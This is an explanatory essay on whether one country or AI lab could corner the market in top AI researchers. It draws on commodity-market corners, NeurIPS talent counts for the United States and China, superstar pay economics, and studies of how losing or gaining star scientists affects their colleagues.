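# Can one country or company corner the world's top AI researchers?

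## What it would take to corner a market in researchers

Frontier AI researchers are the people whose work advances the most capable AI models, a far smaller group than everyone who works with AI. They work mostly at frontier labs, the companies or institutes that train models at or near the best in the world, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Since 2025 labs have competed for the best-known researchers with offers that reportedly reached $100 million, and governments have tried to attract them with visas, grants and jobs. Some labs and governments may also hope to hold back their rivals. If one company or country gathered enough of these researchers, others might be unable to build comparable systems, at least for long enough to matter.

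The word for such an attempt is cornering, and it comes from the trade in commodities and shares.

### How corners work, and how they end

Cornering a market means holding so much of a scarce supply that rivals can get what they need only on the holder's terms. The classic version uses futures contracts, which are promises to deliver a good at a set place and date. When the date comes, a trader who has sold such a contract must either deliver the good or buy the contract back. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, describes a corner as the use of monopoly power at that moment. The cornerer holds contracts for more of the good than the delivery point has in stock. Sellers would have to bring in the rest from increasingly distant places at rising cost, so they will pay the cornerer a high price to get out of the contract instead. Pirrong documented 124 manipulations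 of this type in the United States between 1867 and 1921.

A high price also attracts new supply. During the cotton corners of 1903 and 1909–10, English spinners shipped cotton from Liverpool to the United States to sell at the inflated price, then shipped it back once the corner was over. The cornerer also has to sell a large stockpile into a falling market, which traders call "burying the corpse". Anyone who misjudges how much new supply will arrive can lose a fortune, as happened in the Leiter wheat corner of 1898.

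The best-known modern case is silver. Members of the Hunt family, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought heavily in the second half of 1979. By the end of that year, they and related companies held more than 195 million ounces, according to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a report by the SEC, the American securities regulator. Their holdings equaled about 15 percent of estimated world stocks, or 57 percent of reported U.S. stocks. About half the position was in futures, where a $30,000 deposit controlled more than $170,000 worth of silver. The price rose from under $10 an ounce before August 1979 to more than $50 on January 17, 1980.

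Then, in January, the exchanges capped the size of silver positions, and later that month they stopped almost all trades except those that closed out an existing position. The price fell to $10.80 by March 27. The Hunts could not meet the demands for cash and defaulted, with silver debts of about $1.75 billion. They needed a $1.1 billion loan to settle with their creditors. The two brothers at the centre of the episode lost more than $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*. Some economists still doubt that the brothers were trying to rig the price, though a federal jury found in 1988 that they had conspired to corner the market.

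Allen, Litov and Mei (2004), in *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage*, studied fourteen corners between 1863 and 1980 and classed the Hunts' as a failure. In their account, corners fail when a lot of new supply reaches the market or the government steps in. Both could happen to a buyer of researchers, since universities and other labs can train more people and a legislature or competition authority can intervene.

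A corner in researchers would lack one part of the mechanism, the delivery deadline. A trader who has sold silver for March delivery must find silver by March. A rival lab has no date by which it must hire anyone, and it already has researchers of its own. A corner in shares or silver therefore requires only the supply that is for sale, whereas a corner in researchers requires hiring people away from their jobs. The nearest thing to a delivery date is the pace of AI progress. If a lab that falls a year behind can never catch up, a year's shortage of researchers could put it out of the competition for good; otherwise, it can wait for the shortage to end.

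### Why people are harder to hoard than silver

Unlike silver, researchers can quit, and economists have worked out some of the consequences. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991) analyses an entrepreneur who borrows money for a project that depends on the entrepreneur's own skills. If the entrepreneur walks out, the investor can seize the equipment but not the skills. Human capital is "inalienable" in the sense that nobody can transfer it to a new owner or take it as security for a debt.

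They give an example in which a project earns 10 in each period and the equipment is worth nothing to anyone else. The entrepreneur can credibly promise to work one period for 2 and hand over 8, because the investor can seize the whole 10 at the end of the period if the money does not arrive. No contract can make the same promise credible for two periods, because at the start of the second period the entrepreneur can threaten to quit, which would leave the investor with nothing, and so bargain the wage up from 2 to 5.

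A lab that hires a researcher is in much the same position as the investor in Hart and Moore's model of debt. It can pay a great deal today for four years of work, and the researcher can renegotiate next year. The entrepreneur in the model stays only because they can earn nothing without the equipment. The equivalent in AI is compute, the computing power that researchers need to run experiments and to train and operate models. Losing access to a frontier lab's compute would strongly deter researchers from leaving if no other lab had plenty, but it deters them little as long as several rivals can offer about as much.

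Unlike silver, researchers also add to their own supply by teaching colleagues, who can then leave too, and high pay gives students a reason to enter the field. But training a researcher takes years, much longer than shipping cotton from Liverpool, so a shortage of researchers could in principle outlast a shortage of cotton.

Keeping the researchers is also expensive. Silver in a vault costs its owner storage and interest, while researchers have to be paid whether or not they do anything useful. Hale reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) that Anthropic's staff were costing it over $100,000 per person per month by November 2026. At that rate, a thousand people cost $1.2 billion a year. The buyer also cannot be sure what it is paying for, because researchers are not interchangeable like ounces of pure silver, and two with similar records may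 be worth very different amounts to the same project.

### What frontier researchers do and how labs pay them

Making a model takes people, compute, data, and the know-how a lab has gained from its earlier models. Researchers generally start by collecting and filtering a very large amount of text, code and other material. They test changes to the model's design and training method on small models, which take little compute to train, and keep the changes that seem likely to help at full size. Then they commit a large block of compute to training the full model. After that, they train it further on particular tasks and on feedback about its answers, and test it. They use what they learn about which ideas failed when they make the next model, and much of this knowledge exists only in their heads.

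AI research calls for several different talents. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, mentions people who are good at inventing algorithms, at research engineering, or at getting many chips to work together. Many senior researchers also manage teams. The essay focuses most on research taste, a sense for which experiments are worth running. Some researchers can succeed at what the field calls "yolo runs", making many ambitious changes at once on intuition, where most people would have to test each change separately.

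Taste is worth so much because compute is scarce. In an example from Epoch AI, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a star from three. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, since they arrive at the same two insights. The numbers are invented, and Epoch AI concedes that it knows of no good way to measure researcher quality. Still, the example explains why a lab might bid for one person when it could hire several others for the same money.

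It also explains some of the pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect", in which a small edge in ability earns a very large premium when one person's work can reach a huge market and a larger number of slightly worse people cannot replace it. Epoch AI roughly estimates yearly pay at $50,000 for a postdoc (a junior academic on a temporary contract), $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and over $30 million for the stars, a figure based on news reports. If the superstar effect is at work, this six-hundredfold gap in pay is poor evidence of how large the gap in ability is. Companies may also be paying partly for secrets, since top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run.

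Much of this pay comes as shares that vest, meaning that the employee gradually gains ownership of them by staying. Most technology companies require four to five years of service for the full grant, according to 商傳媒's *AI新創造富神話 OpenAI工程師持股傳飆破5000萬美元* (2026), a Taiwanese business report. Anyone who leaves sooner normally forfeits the unvested shares.

So vesting makes quitting expensive, but some people quit anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up his equity to leave, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). Shares that employees already own can make them more likely to leave, because rich people need their jobs less. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading that autumn, Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of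 Anthropic Employees?*

### Six conditions

A buyer who wanted to turn hiring into a lasting lead in AI would have to manage all of the following.

1. Identify the right people. Much of the best work is secret, and teams do most of it, so outsiders may not know who made the difference.
2. Outbid rivals, including the current employer, who can answer with a counter-bid.
3. Hold the people it has hired, after their shares vest and after the next offer arrives.
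4. Keep their knowledge in, so that methods do not reach rivals through departing colleagues, papers or conversation.
5. Outlast the training of replacements elsewhere.
6. Turn the talent into better systems, which takes enough compute and data to keep everyone usefully busy.

Moderate doubts about each condition add up quickly. Someone who gave each a 70 percent chance of being met, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of meeting them all at about 12 percent. The conditions are not really independent, which raises that figure, because a buyer rich enough to hire people is probably rich enough to keep them. But strong evidence that a buyer could hire the researchers is not enough to show that it could corner the market.

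A buyer can hold a large share of the researchers, as the United States already does as a country, without cornering the market. The Hunt brothers had a position equal to more than half of America's reported silver and still failed to corner that market. A corner exists only if rivals cannot get the researchers they need except on the holder's terms. For that to happen, the researchers' knowledge must not leak to rivals, and replacements must be slow to arrive.

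Cornering the researchers is also different from having a durable lead, which is an advantage in the AI systems themselves that lasts after rivals have had time to respond. A lab with far more compute than anyone else might keep a durable lead with an ordinary share of the researchers. A lab could also corner the researchers and get no lead from it, if it had too little compute to run their experiments.

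### Companies and states

A company's main tools are pay and compute. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion when it filed to go public in October 2026, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A company can also offer a little influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a class of stock that gives employees votes on certain limited matters. But a company has few ways to stop a researcher from leaving for a competitor, beyond whatever contract terms the local courts will enforce.

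A state decides which foreigners may enter, work and settle, and some states also restrict who may leave. Hart and Moore assume that a person who breaks a contract faces no jail or physical punishment. Private employers cannot impose those penalties, but a government can change the law to allow them.

In one respect, a country can keep researchers more easily than a company can, because a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is a loss to OpenAI but not to the United States. But a country has more difficulty using the researchers it attracts. Its government usually does not employ them, set their pay or own the chips they work on, and the labs within its borders have strong reasons to keep secrets from each other.

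The two kinds of corner would probably also end differently. Lawmakers or a competition authority can break up a company's corner, much as the exchanges' new rules helped to end the Hunts'. No authority has that power over a state, so other countries would have to break a national corner with their own job offers and universities.

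## Where top AI researchers work and how concentrated they are

The most detailed count of top AI researchers uses the author lists of one conference, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submitted papers, and many people in the field regard it as the best place to publish work on machine learning. MacroPolo (2020), an American think tank, looked up the careers of people with papers at the 2019 conference, and later did the same for 2022. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, took over the series.

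The newest edition, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), is the first to put China ahead. In its 2025 sample, 41 percent of authors worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, the United States led China 46 percent to 27 percent.

### How the count works

MacroPolo's staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages for each author's first degree, highest degree and current employer. They used the country of the first degree as a proxy for the researcher's origin. Researchers count toward the country they work in, so a Tencent researcher in the United States counts as American-based even though Tencent is Chinese.

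All this took a lot of time, so the early samples were small. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* lists 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That margin is wide for 867 people but roughly what 186 independent draws would give, which seems right because co-authors often work at the same place.

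The 2025 conference had 5,823 papers and 25,677 authors. The Carnegie researchers took career histories from OpenReview, the platform that NeurIPS uses for submissions, and processed them with AI tools and human checks, as Stan explained in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026). They could establish the education and employer of 10,280 people. This sample is far larger than MacroPolo's but may be less representative, because authors fill in their own OpenReview profiles. If students at Chinese universities do so more carefully than engineers at American companies, the sample overstates China's share, regardless of its size.

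헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, puts 4,174 of the authors in China and 3,514 in the United States. Continental Europe had 706, South Korea 487, the United Kingdom 312 and Singapore 271.

The American share has fallen sharply since 2019, when it was almost three-fifths, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). But NeurIPS has grown so fast that the number of authors in the United States has probably risen. The 2022 conference accepted 2,671 papers. At the 4.7 authors per paper in MacroPolo's sample, that is at most 12,500 people, about 5,800 of whom worked in the United States. By the same calculation, the number in the United States rose to almost 8,800 in 2025, while the number in China roughly tripled, from 3,400 to 10,400.

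China gained because it educated more of the authors and kept more of those it educated. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 57.4 percent of the 2025 sample, up from 46.3 percent in 2022, and 68.7 percent of them worked in China, up from 56.6 percent. The two changes contributed about equally. Together they raised the share of all authors who had graduated from Chinese universities and worked in China from 26 percent to 39 percent, and either change alone would have raised it to about 32 percent. The Economist, in its own count, found that half of the researchers at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

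The United States still gains more researchers from abroad than any other country. It had 2,300 authors with first degrees from other countries, while only 155 graduates of American universities had moved abroad, for a net gain of 2,145. China had a net loss of 1,729. For every graduate of an American university working in China, 30 graduates of Chinese universities worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Chinese researchers who move to the United States tend to stay. Of 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed up in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), 87 were still there six years later.

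These figures compare where people took their first degree with where they are now, which may be twenty years later for a senior researcher, so they don't measure yearly flows. The same is true of the national retention rates, which are 89 percent for the United States, 77 percent for South Korea, 69 percent for China and 60 percent for Europe. A doctoral student in Beijing who has never looked for a job probably counts as retained by China.

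### Two sets of figures for 2022

Accounts of this series give different figures for 2022. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reported Carnegie figures of 46.4 percent for the United States and 27.1 percent for China. Earlier accounts, which relied on MacroPolo's edition, gave 42 and 28 percent. The text of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) also includes a figure of 42 percent, but it is the share of researchers working outside their home country.

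The most likely explanation is that the Carnegie researchers recounted 2022 with a larger sample. Their figures for that year include 1,460 graduates of Chinese universities, or 46.3 percent of the total, which implies about 3,150 authors, compared with MacroPolo's 867. The shares by country of origin also differ, most visibly for South Korea, which had 2 percent of the authors in MacroPolo's edition, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, and 4.8 percent in the newer figures.

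| | 2022, MacroPolo edition | 2022, Carnegie edition | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in sample | 867 | about 3,150 (implied) | 10,280 |
| Working in the United States | 42% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 28% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| First degree from China | 47% | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| First degree from the United States | 18% | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| First degree from South Korea | 2% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

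This explanation also fits KrASIA's report that 38 percent of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie counts imply 32 percent for 2022 and 36 percent for 2025, which matches the four-point rise that the Carnegie Endowment announced. Comparing KrASIA's 38 percent for 2022 with Carnegie's 36 percent for 2025 would wrongly suggest that the share had fallen.

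The two sets of figures for where people work agree within MacroPolo's margin of error, and the United States led comfortably in 2022 in both.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all the holders. The index is 1 when a single holder has everything and 0.1 when ten holders have equal shares (10 × 0.1²). Squaring gives large holders more weight, so the index is higher for a market with one very large holder than for one with several medium-sized holders.

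The squared shares of the two leading countries in 2025 add up to 0.406² + 0.342², or about 0.28. Europe, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore together add less than 0.01. The total of about 0.29 is equivalent to three and a half countries with equal shares. The two-country figure for 2022 was also about 0.29, so concentration hardly changed even though China and the United States swapped places.

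Three-quarters of the researchers work in the United States or China, but neither country is close to cornering them. To halve China's group, the United States would have to attract about 2,090 more of the researchers in the sample, nearly as many as it has drawn so far from the whole world. China would still have about 2,090, more than Europe, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore combined. The index doesn't measure whether that would be enough to build competitive models.

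The national index also counts each country as one holder, although its researchers work for many employers with much smaller shares. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reported a broad count of 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024. The largest employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had 3,453, followed by Tsinghua University with 2,667 and Peking University with 2,123. The technology companies Tencent and Alibaba had 992 and 633. Even if all the other researchers worked for employers as large as Peking University, the index across employers would be only about 0.04. A company trying to corner this broad group would start from a very small share.

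### What conference papers leave out

Nine of the top ten institutions in 2025 were universities, and Google was the only company. The ranking uses MacroPolo's method, which gives each paper one point, divides it equally among the authors and credits each share to the author's institution. The top ten were Peking University, Tsinghua, South Korea's KAIST, Shanghai Jiao Tong, MIT, Stanford, Google, the University of Science and Technology of China, Zhejiang University and the University of Illinois. Google had ranked first in 2022, when Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. OpenAI and Anthropic did not make the top ten in either year.

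Researchers at frontier labs are missing from the sample because the labs publish little of their most valuable work. A professor who joins one may stop publishing and drop out of the sample. If the lab is American, that lowers the measured American share, even when the professor came from abroad and the United States has gained a researcher. Google's fall from first to seventh could reflect more secrecy, faster growth at Chinese universities, or both, so it is not good evidence that Google lost its best people.

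Universities get credit for their students. A student with one accepted paper counts as much in the national shares as the scientist who runs a lab's training programme. The conference also accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, on topics ranging from new model designs to ways of compressing old ones. The Carnegie Endowment calls the conference's authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, which overstates how selective a group of almost 26,000 is.

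A first degree is also a rough guide to origin, since someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Illinois counts as American. The country of work can be misleading too, as Kaiming He's career shows. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. There he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a way to train much deeper neural networks. The paper is the most cited research of this century by Nature's count. Under the series' rules, that counts as work done in China, though an American company paid for it. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

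### If only a few thousand people matter

The quality of the next leading model probably depends on hundreds or low thousands of researchers worldwide, but that is a guess, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* tracks the labs' staff, revenue, funding and compute. Total headcount gives only an upper limit on the number of researchers at a lab, because it includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters.

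Lists of people credited with a model or named to a team show more directly who works at a lab, but they give a less consistent picture than NeurIPS authorship does. The Economist found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, while a leaked list showed that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, as 凤凰网 reported. Among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, 36 percent had a first degree from China. Labs in the same country can apparently draw on quite different groups of people, so the conference average is a poor guide to any one lab.

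The narrower the definition of a top researcher, the better the United States does. The research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Among NeurIPS authors, China's lead is much smaller. Tsinghua's academic search platform compiled a list of 2,000 leading AI scholars for 2022, of whom 1,146 (57.3 percent) were in the United States and 232 (11.6 percent) in China, according to Caixin's *China Has Only a Fraction of the U.S.’ Top AI Research Talent* (2023). MacroPolo looked at the 955 researchers whose papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation in 2022, treating them as roughly the top 2 percent of the field, and found that far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country.

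Those two narrow counts are four years old, and lists of leading scholars are slow to include young people. China may have gained at the very top since then, as it has among NeurIPS authors generally. But a country could lead among all 26,000 authors and still trail far behind among the 500 people who matter most. The conference figures cannot show how a country ranks among those 500, because they would make up only 2 percent of the authors and many of the 500 probably do not publish.

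A company could also more plausibly corner the top researchers if only a small group matters. In an invented case where 2,000 researchers matter, one lab employs 40 percent of them and three rivals employ 20 percent each. The Herfindahl index is 0.16 + 3 × 0.04, or 0.28, the same as for the two leading countries. But the largest lab could double its share to 80 percent by hiring 800 people. They would cost $800 million a year at Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 million each, or $24 billion a year at a star's $30 million. A company with Anthropic's $131 billion could pay even the higher amount for a while.

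That assumes rivals would let their researchers go, which they would not. A small group is also easier to lose. If only 300 people matter and 30 of them leave to start a company, the existing labs lose a tenth of the supply. Geography makes leaving easier, because a researcher in San Francisco can often change labs without moving house. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed all the papers at NeurIPS 2025 and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs.

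### Job moves between companies

Researchers' job changes show which companies attract AI staff and whether those companies keep their position. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) uses a database of about 535 million employment records to reconstruct moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. It ranks the companies by PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it hires from companies with high scores. The leaders in the United States in 2022 were Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were also in the top ten.

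Walmart and General Motors appear because the study defines AI talent very broadly. It counts a move if the title or description of the job the person left contains any of 213 terms, in categories that include robotics, automation products and hardware. Very few of these people could lead work on a frontier model. The study also covers only publicly traded companies, so it has no data on OpenAI or Anthropic. Its data end just as the present boom begins.

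Within those limits, AI hiring became more concentrated. Across the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, the top tenth of companies hired 55.8 percent of AI workers who changed employers in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. The figure for other workers stayed around 83 percent, so AI hiring moved closer to the rest of the job market, which was already more concentrated.

In the researchers' model, an American company with twice as many past AI hires as another also attracts about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other jobs. An advantage of that size would build up slowly. It may not come from past hiring, since a company that is a good place to work would attract people year after year.

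The leading positions were less secure than the concentration suggests. Li and colleagues defined the core as the top tenth of companies by PageRank. On average, 27 percent of the American companies in the AI core dropped out by the next year, compared with under 10 percent in the core for other jobs. Companies outside the core were about three times as likely to enter it in AI as in other jobs. Some of this turnover is probably noise, because there are far fewer job moves in AI and a handful of hires can change a small company's rank. The very largest companies may have been much safer than the average member of the core.

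## How much one top researcher adds

Nobody has measured how much one researcher adds to a frontier model, and pay is a poor guide. There is better evidence from other sciences, where economists have studied what happened to colleagues when a star scientist died, lost a job or arrived from abroad.

### Why a small edge can earn a fortune

The superstar effect, which Rosen described in 1981, depends on a huge market for one person's work and a lack of good substitutes. A singer can sell the same recording to any number of people, but even the best plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so plumbers don't become superstars.

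If ten million people would each pay $1 more for the better of two albums, the better singer can earn up to $10 million more, although no listener thinks the difference is worth more than a dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while other hugely popular singers, such as Ed Sheeran and Lana Del Rey, earned closer to $5–25 million. Few people would say she sings several times better than they do. The same pattern appears in American wages across occupations. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is only 1.4.

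The part about substitutes is open to dispute. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that Rosen's model does not require it, since talented people earn disproportionately more in total because they produce more. Perri instead uses poor substitutes to explain why talented people would earn disproportionately more for the same amount of work. Substitutes therefore matter a lot for researchers, who sell their time rather than copies of their work.

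Epoch AI argues that AI researchers fit both parts of the theory. ChatGPT had almost a billion users in May 2026, and a handful of models served all of them, so one person's improvement could reach every user. The shortage of compute makes people with good research taste hard to replace. Competition makes top researchers even more valuable. If the winner of a race to automate human work stands to earn trillions of dollars a year, even a small improvement in a lab's chances of winning is worth a lot of money. Some of what labs spend on researchers may be socially wasteful, like the huge sums high-frequency traders spend to trade slightly faster.

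On this account, a star who earns 30 times as much as a colleague might be only twice as good. But the gap in ability could be large, because the skills that research takes may multiply rather than add up. Someone 50 percent better than a colleague at each of five skills would then be 7.6 times as productive (1.5⁵). The labs might also be wrong about how much quality matters, a possibility that Epoch AI raises only in a footnote. We can't tell from pay which of these explanations is right.

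### The value of a 2 percent improvement

Another way to value a researcher's work is by the compute it saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and a researcher makes it 2 percent more productive. Getting the same results without the researcher would cost the lab about $200 million more, so it could pay the researcher nearly that much and still save money. An improvement of only 0.3 percent would cover a star's $30 million salary. A lab that spends $1 billion a year on compute would need a 3 percent improvement to cover it, so the labs with the most compute can afford to bid the most for the same person.

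The lab should subtract the gains it would have made without the star. If a researcher paid $1 million could have achieved a 1.5 percent improvement, the star adds only half a percentage point, or $50 million. If a colleague would have found the same improvement six months later, the star adds $100 million.

A second top researcher may also add less than the first. Epoch AI mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that treats AI research as apple picking. In the model, researchers search for ideas independently and find new ones at a rate proportional to the number left, so each additional researcher of the same quality adds much less than the one before.

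For example, suppose there are ten ideas to find and each star has a 30 percent chance of finding each one. The first star finds three on average. The second also finds three, but about one is a repeat, so the second adds about 2.1 new ones. The tenth adds only about 0.1. Suppose also that a researcher who is merely very good has a 20 percent chance of finding each idea. The middle column of the table gives the totals under these assumptions. The right-hand column gives the totals if equally good researchers all find the same ideas, which is closer to how Epoch AI explains the high price of stars.

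| Team | Ideas found if members search independently | Ideas found if equals find the same ones |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 3.0 | 3 |
| Five stars | 8.3 | 3 |
| Ten stars | 9.7 | 3 |
| Ten very good researchers | 8.9 | 2 |

If people search for ideas independently, ten very good researchers outperform five stars, and a lab has little reason to pay superstar salaries. If equally good people find the same ideas, one star outperforms any number of very good researchers, but a second star adds nothing to the same lab. Real research is presumably somewhere in between.

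Neither case gives a lab much reason to hoard stars for their output alone. In the independent case, a lab with five stars that hires a rival's five raises its total from 8.3 ideas to 9.7. The rival loses its 8.3 ideas, except for any that the rest of its staff can find. Hoarding would help a lab mainly by hurting the rival, and the rival could make up much of the loss by replacing the stars with very good people.

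### Deaths of star scientists

Good scientists seek each other out, so simply comparing people who work with stars to people who don't is misleading. Studying what happens after a star dies suddenly avoids this problem, because nobody chose the timing.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measures how scientists' output changes after a star collaborator dies suddenly. The economists started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, and found 112 who had died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. These stars had published with 5,267 other medical school faculty members, about 47 per star. The economists matched almost all of these co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

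After a star's death, the co-authors' yearly output, weighted by journal influence, fell by 8.2 percent. Excluding papers written with the star, the drop was about 5.3 percent. The decline became statistically significant after three to four years, and output never recovered.

A 5.3 percent fall in output is large for such weak ties. The average co-author had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them nine years before the death. Across 47 co-authors, the fall adds up to roughly the output of two and a half scientists, on top of the loss of the star's own work.

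The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than a source of money or contacts. Those whose topics were closest to the star's had a larger fall, estimated at 12.2 percent. Co-authors of heavily cited stars appeared to lose more than others, but co-authors of heavily funded stars did not. Working at the same institution as the star made no measurable difference.

But the rest of the field may benefit. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looks at 452 star life scientists who died while still active. The economists used keywords and abstracts to identify the small subfields each had worked in, and compared them with similar subfields whose stars had lived. In the affected subfields, former collaborators published 20.7 percent less while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of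 the papers before the deaths, so total output rose by about 5 percent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had worked in other fields. They took on the subfield's central questions, drew on more recent research and mostly did not build on the star's work. Their papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited. These outsiders had apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure in the subfield, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. Fewer outsiders came in where the star had left behind a close-knit group of collaborators.

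So a star can help collaborators and still hold back other approaches. The same could happen inside a frontier lab, where a famous researcher's favourite method may get most of the compute. If so, losing that person would hurt the lab less than the 2008 study suggests. Rivals would also have a reason to try a different approach rather than look for someone equally famous.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

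Between 1933 and 1940 the Nazi government dismissed more than 1,000 Jewish scientists, along with others it considered politically unreliable, according to Clarivate, a company that sells citation data. Some German departments lost some of the world's best scientists for reasons unrelated to how well their colleagues were doing.

In *Peer Effects in Science*, which he revised several times, Waldinger (2008) used the dismissals to study the scientists who stayed. One version covers all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It finds no evidence that losing colleagues, even very good ones, made the others in a department less productive.

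Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* also covers doctoral students and co-authors. The quality of local faculty mattered a great deal for doctoral students, who did not yet have a professional network outside their university. It did not matter for professors, whose output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors.

This fits the American evidence reasonably well. In both countries, scientists did worse after losing a coauthor, but losing a star who had only worked in the same place seems to have made little difference. However, the German data come from a period when teams mattered less in science. In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) suggest this as one reason the dismissals did so little harm to local colleagues. If they are right, the German result is a poor guide to AI labs, where large teams do most of the work.

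In a 2016 follow-up study, which Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also describe, Waldinger found that the dismissals greatly reduced the departments' total output because it became harder for them to recruit other successful scientists. The professors who stayed wrote as much as before.

### Adding more stars

Cornering the top researchers would mean gathering many of them in one place. The closest thing to an experiment came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) identifies 336 who went to the United States, where about 29,000 mathematicians were already active. These émigrés published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about 7 for the Americans.

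They also brought new knowledge, because Soviet and Western mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, helped him. If stars make everyone around them more productive, American mathematicians in the fields the Soviets knew best should have flourished.

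Americans who worked in the same fields as Soviet émigrés did worse after the émigrés arrived. Borjas and Doran compared them with Americans in fields the Soviets had neglected. Their estimates imply that an American whose earlier work overlapped completely with Soviet specialities published 2.2 fewer papers from 1992 to 2008 than one whose work did not overlap at all, a loss of about a third. The Americans with the most overlap also wrote fewer highly cited papers and were more likely to stop publishing. Those who wrote papers with an émigré produced highly cited work at the same rate as before.

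The likely reason is that university posts and journal pages were limited. Young mathematicians without tenure had the most trouble. The émigrés' students did better than other students, but the students of Americans in the overlapping fields did worse, and that loss was larger than the gain. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced the ones Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

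The United States gained some of the world's best mathematicians but produced about as much mathematics as before, which is discouraging for a country that wants to corner a field. It might still have gained relative to the countries they left, which is what matters to someone trying to hold back a rival.

Agrawal and colleagues studied how hiring a star affects a department, using data on 140 evolutionary biology departments in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008. They defined a star as someone in the top 10 percent for citation-weighted publications. During that time, 106 of the departments hired at least one star from elsewhere. After the first star arrived, output per scientist rose by about 46 percent, not counting the star's own papers.

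Almost none of this came from the people who were already there, whose output did not change on average. Output nearly doubled among the 9 percent of them who worked on topics related to the star's, especially those who wrote papers with the star, while the others' output seems to have fallen a little. The department improved mostly because it hired better people afterwards. Scientists who joined after the star were about 64 percent better than those who had joined before, measured by their earlier citation-weighted papers.

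Departments outside the top 25 gained the most. In the top 25, recruits still seemed to improve, but the department's output excluding the star's did not rise. The estimates imply that existing staff in the top departments produced almost half as much as before, which is too large a fall to attribute to one new colleague. There were at most 25 such departments, and something else probably affected output in some of them.

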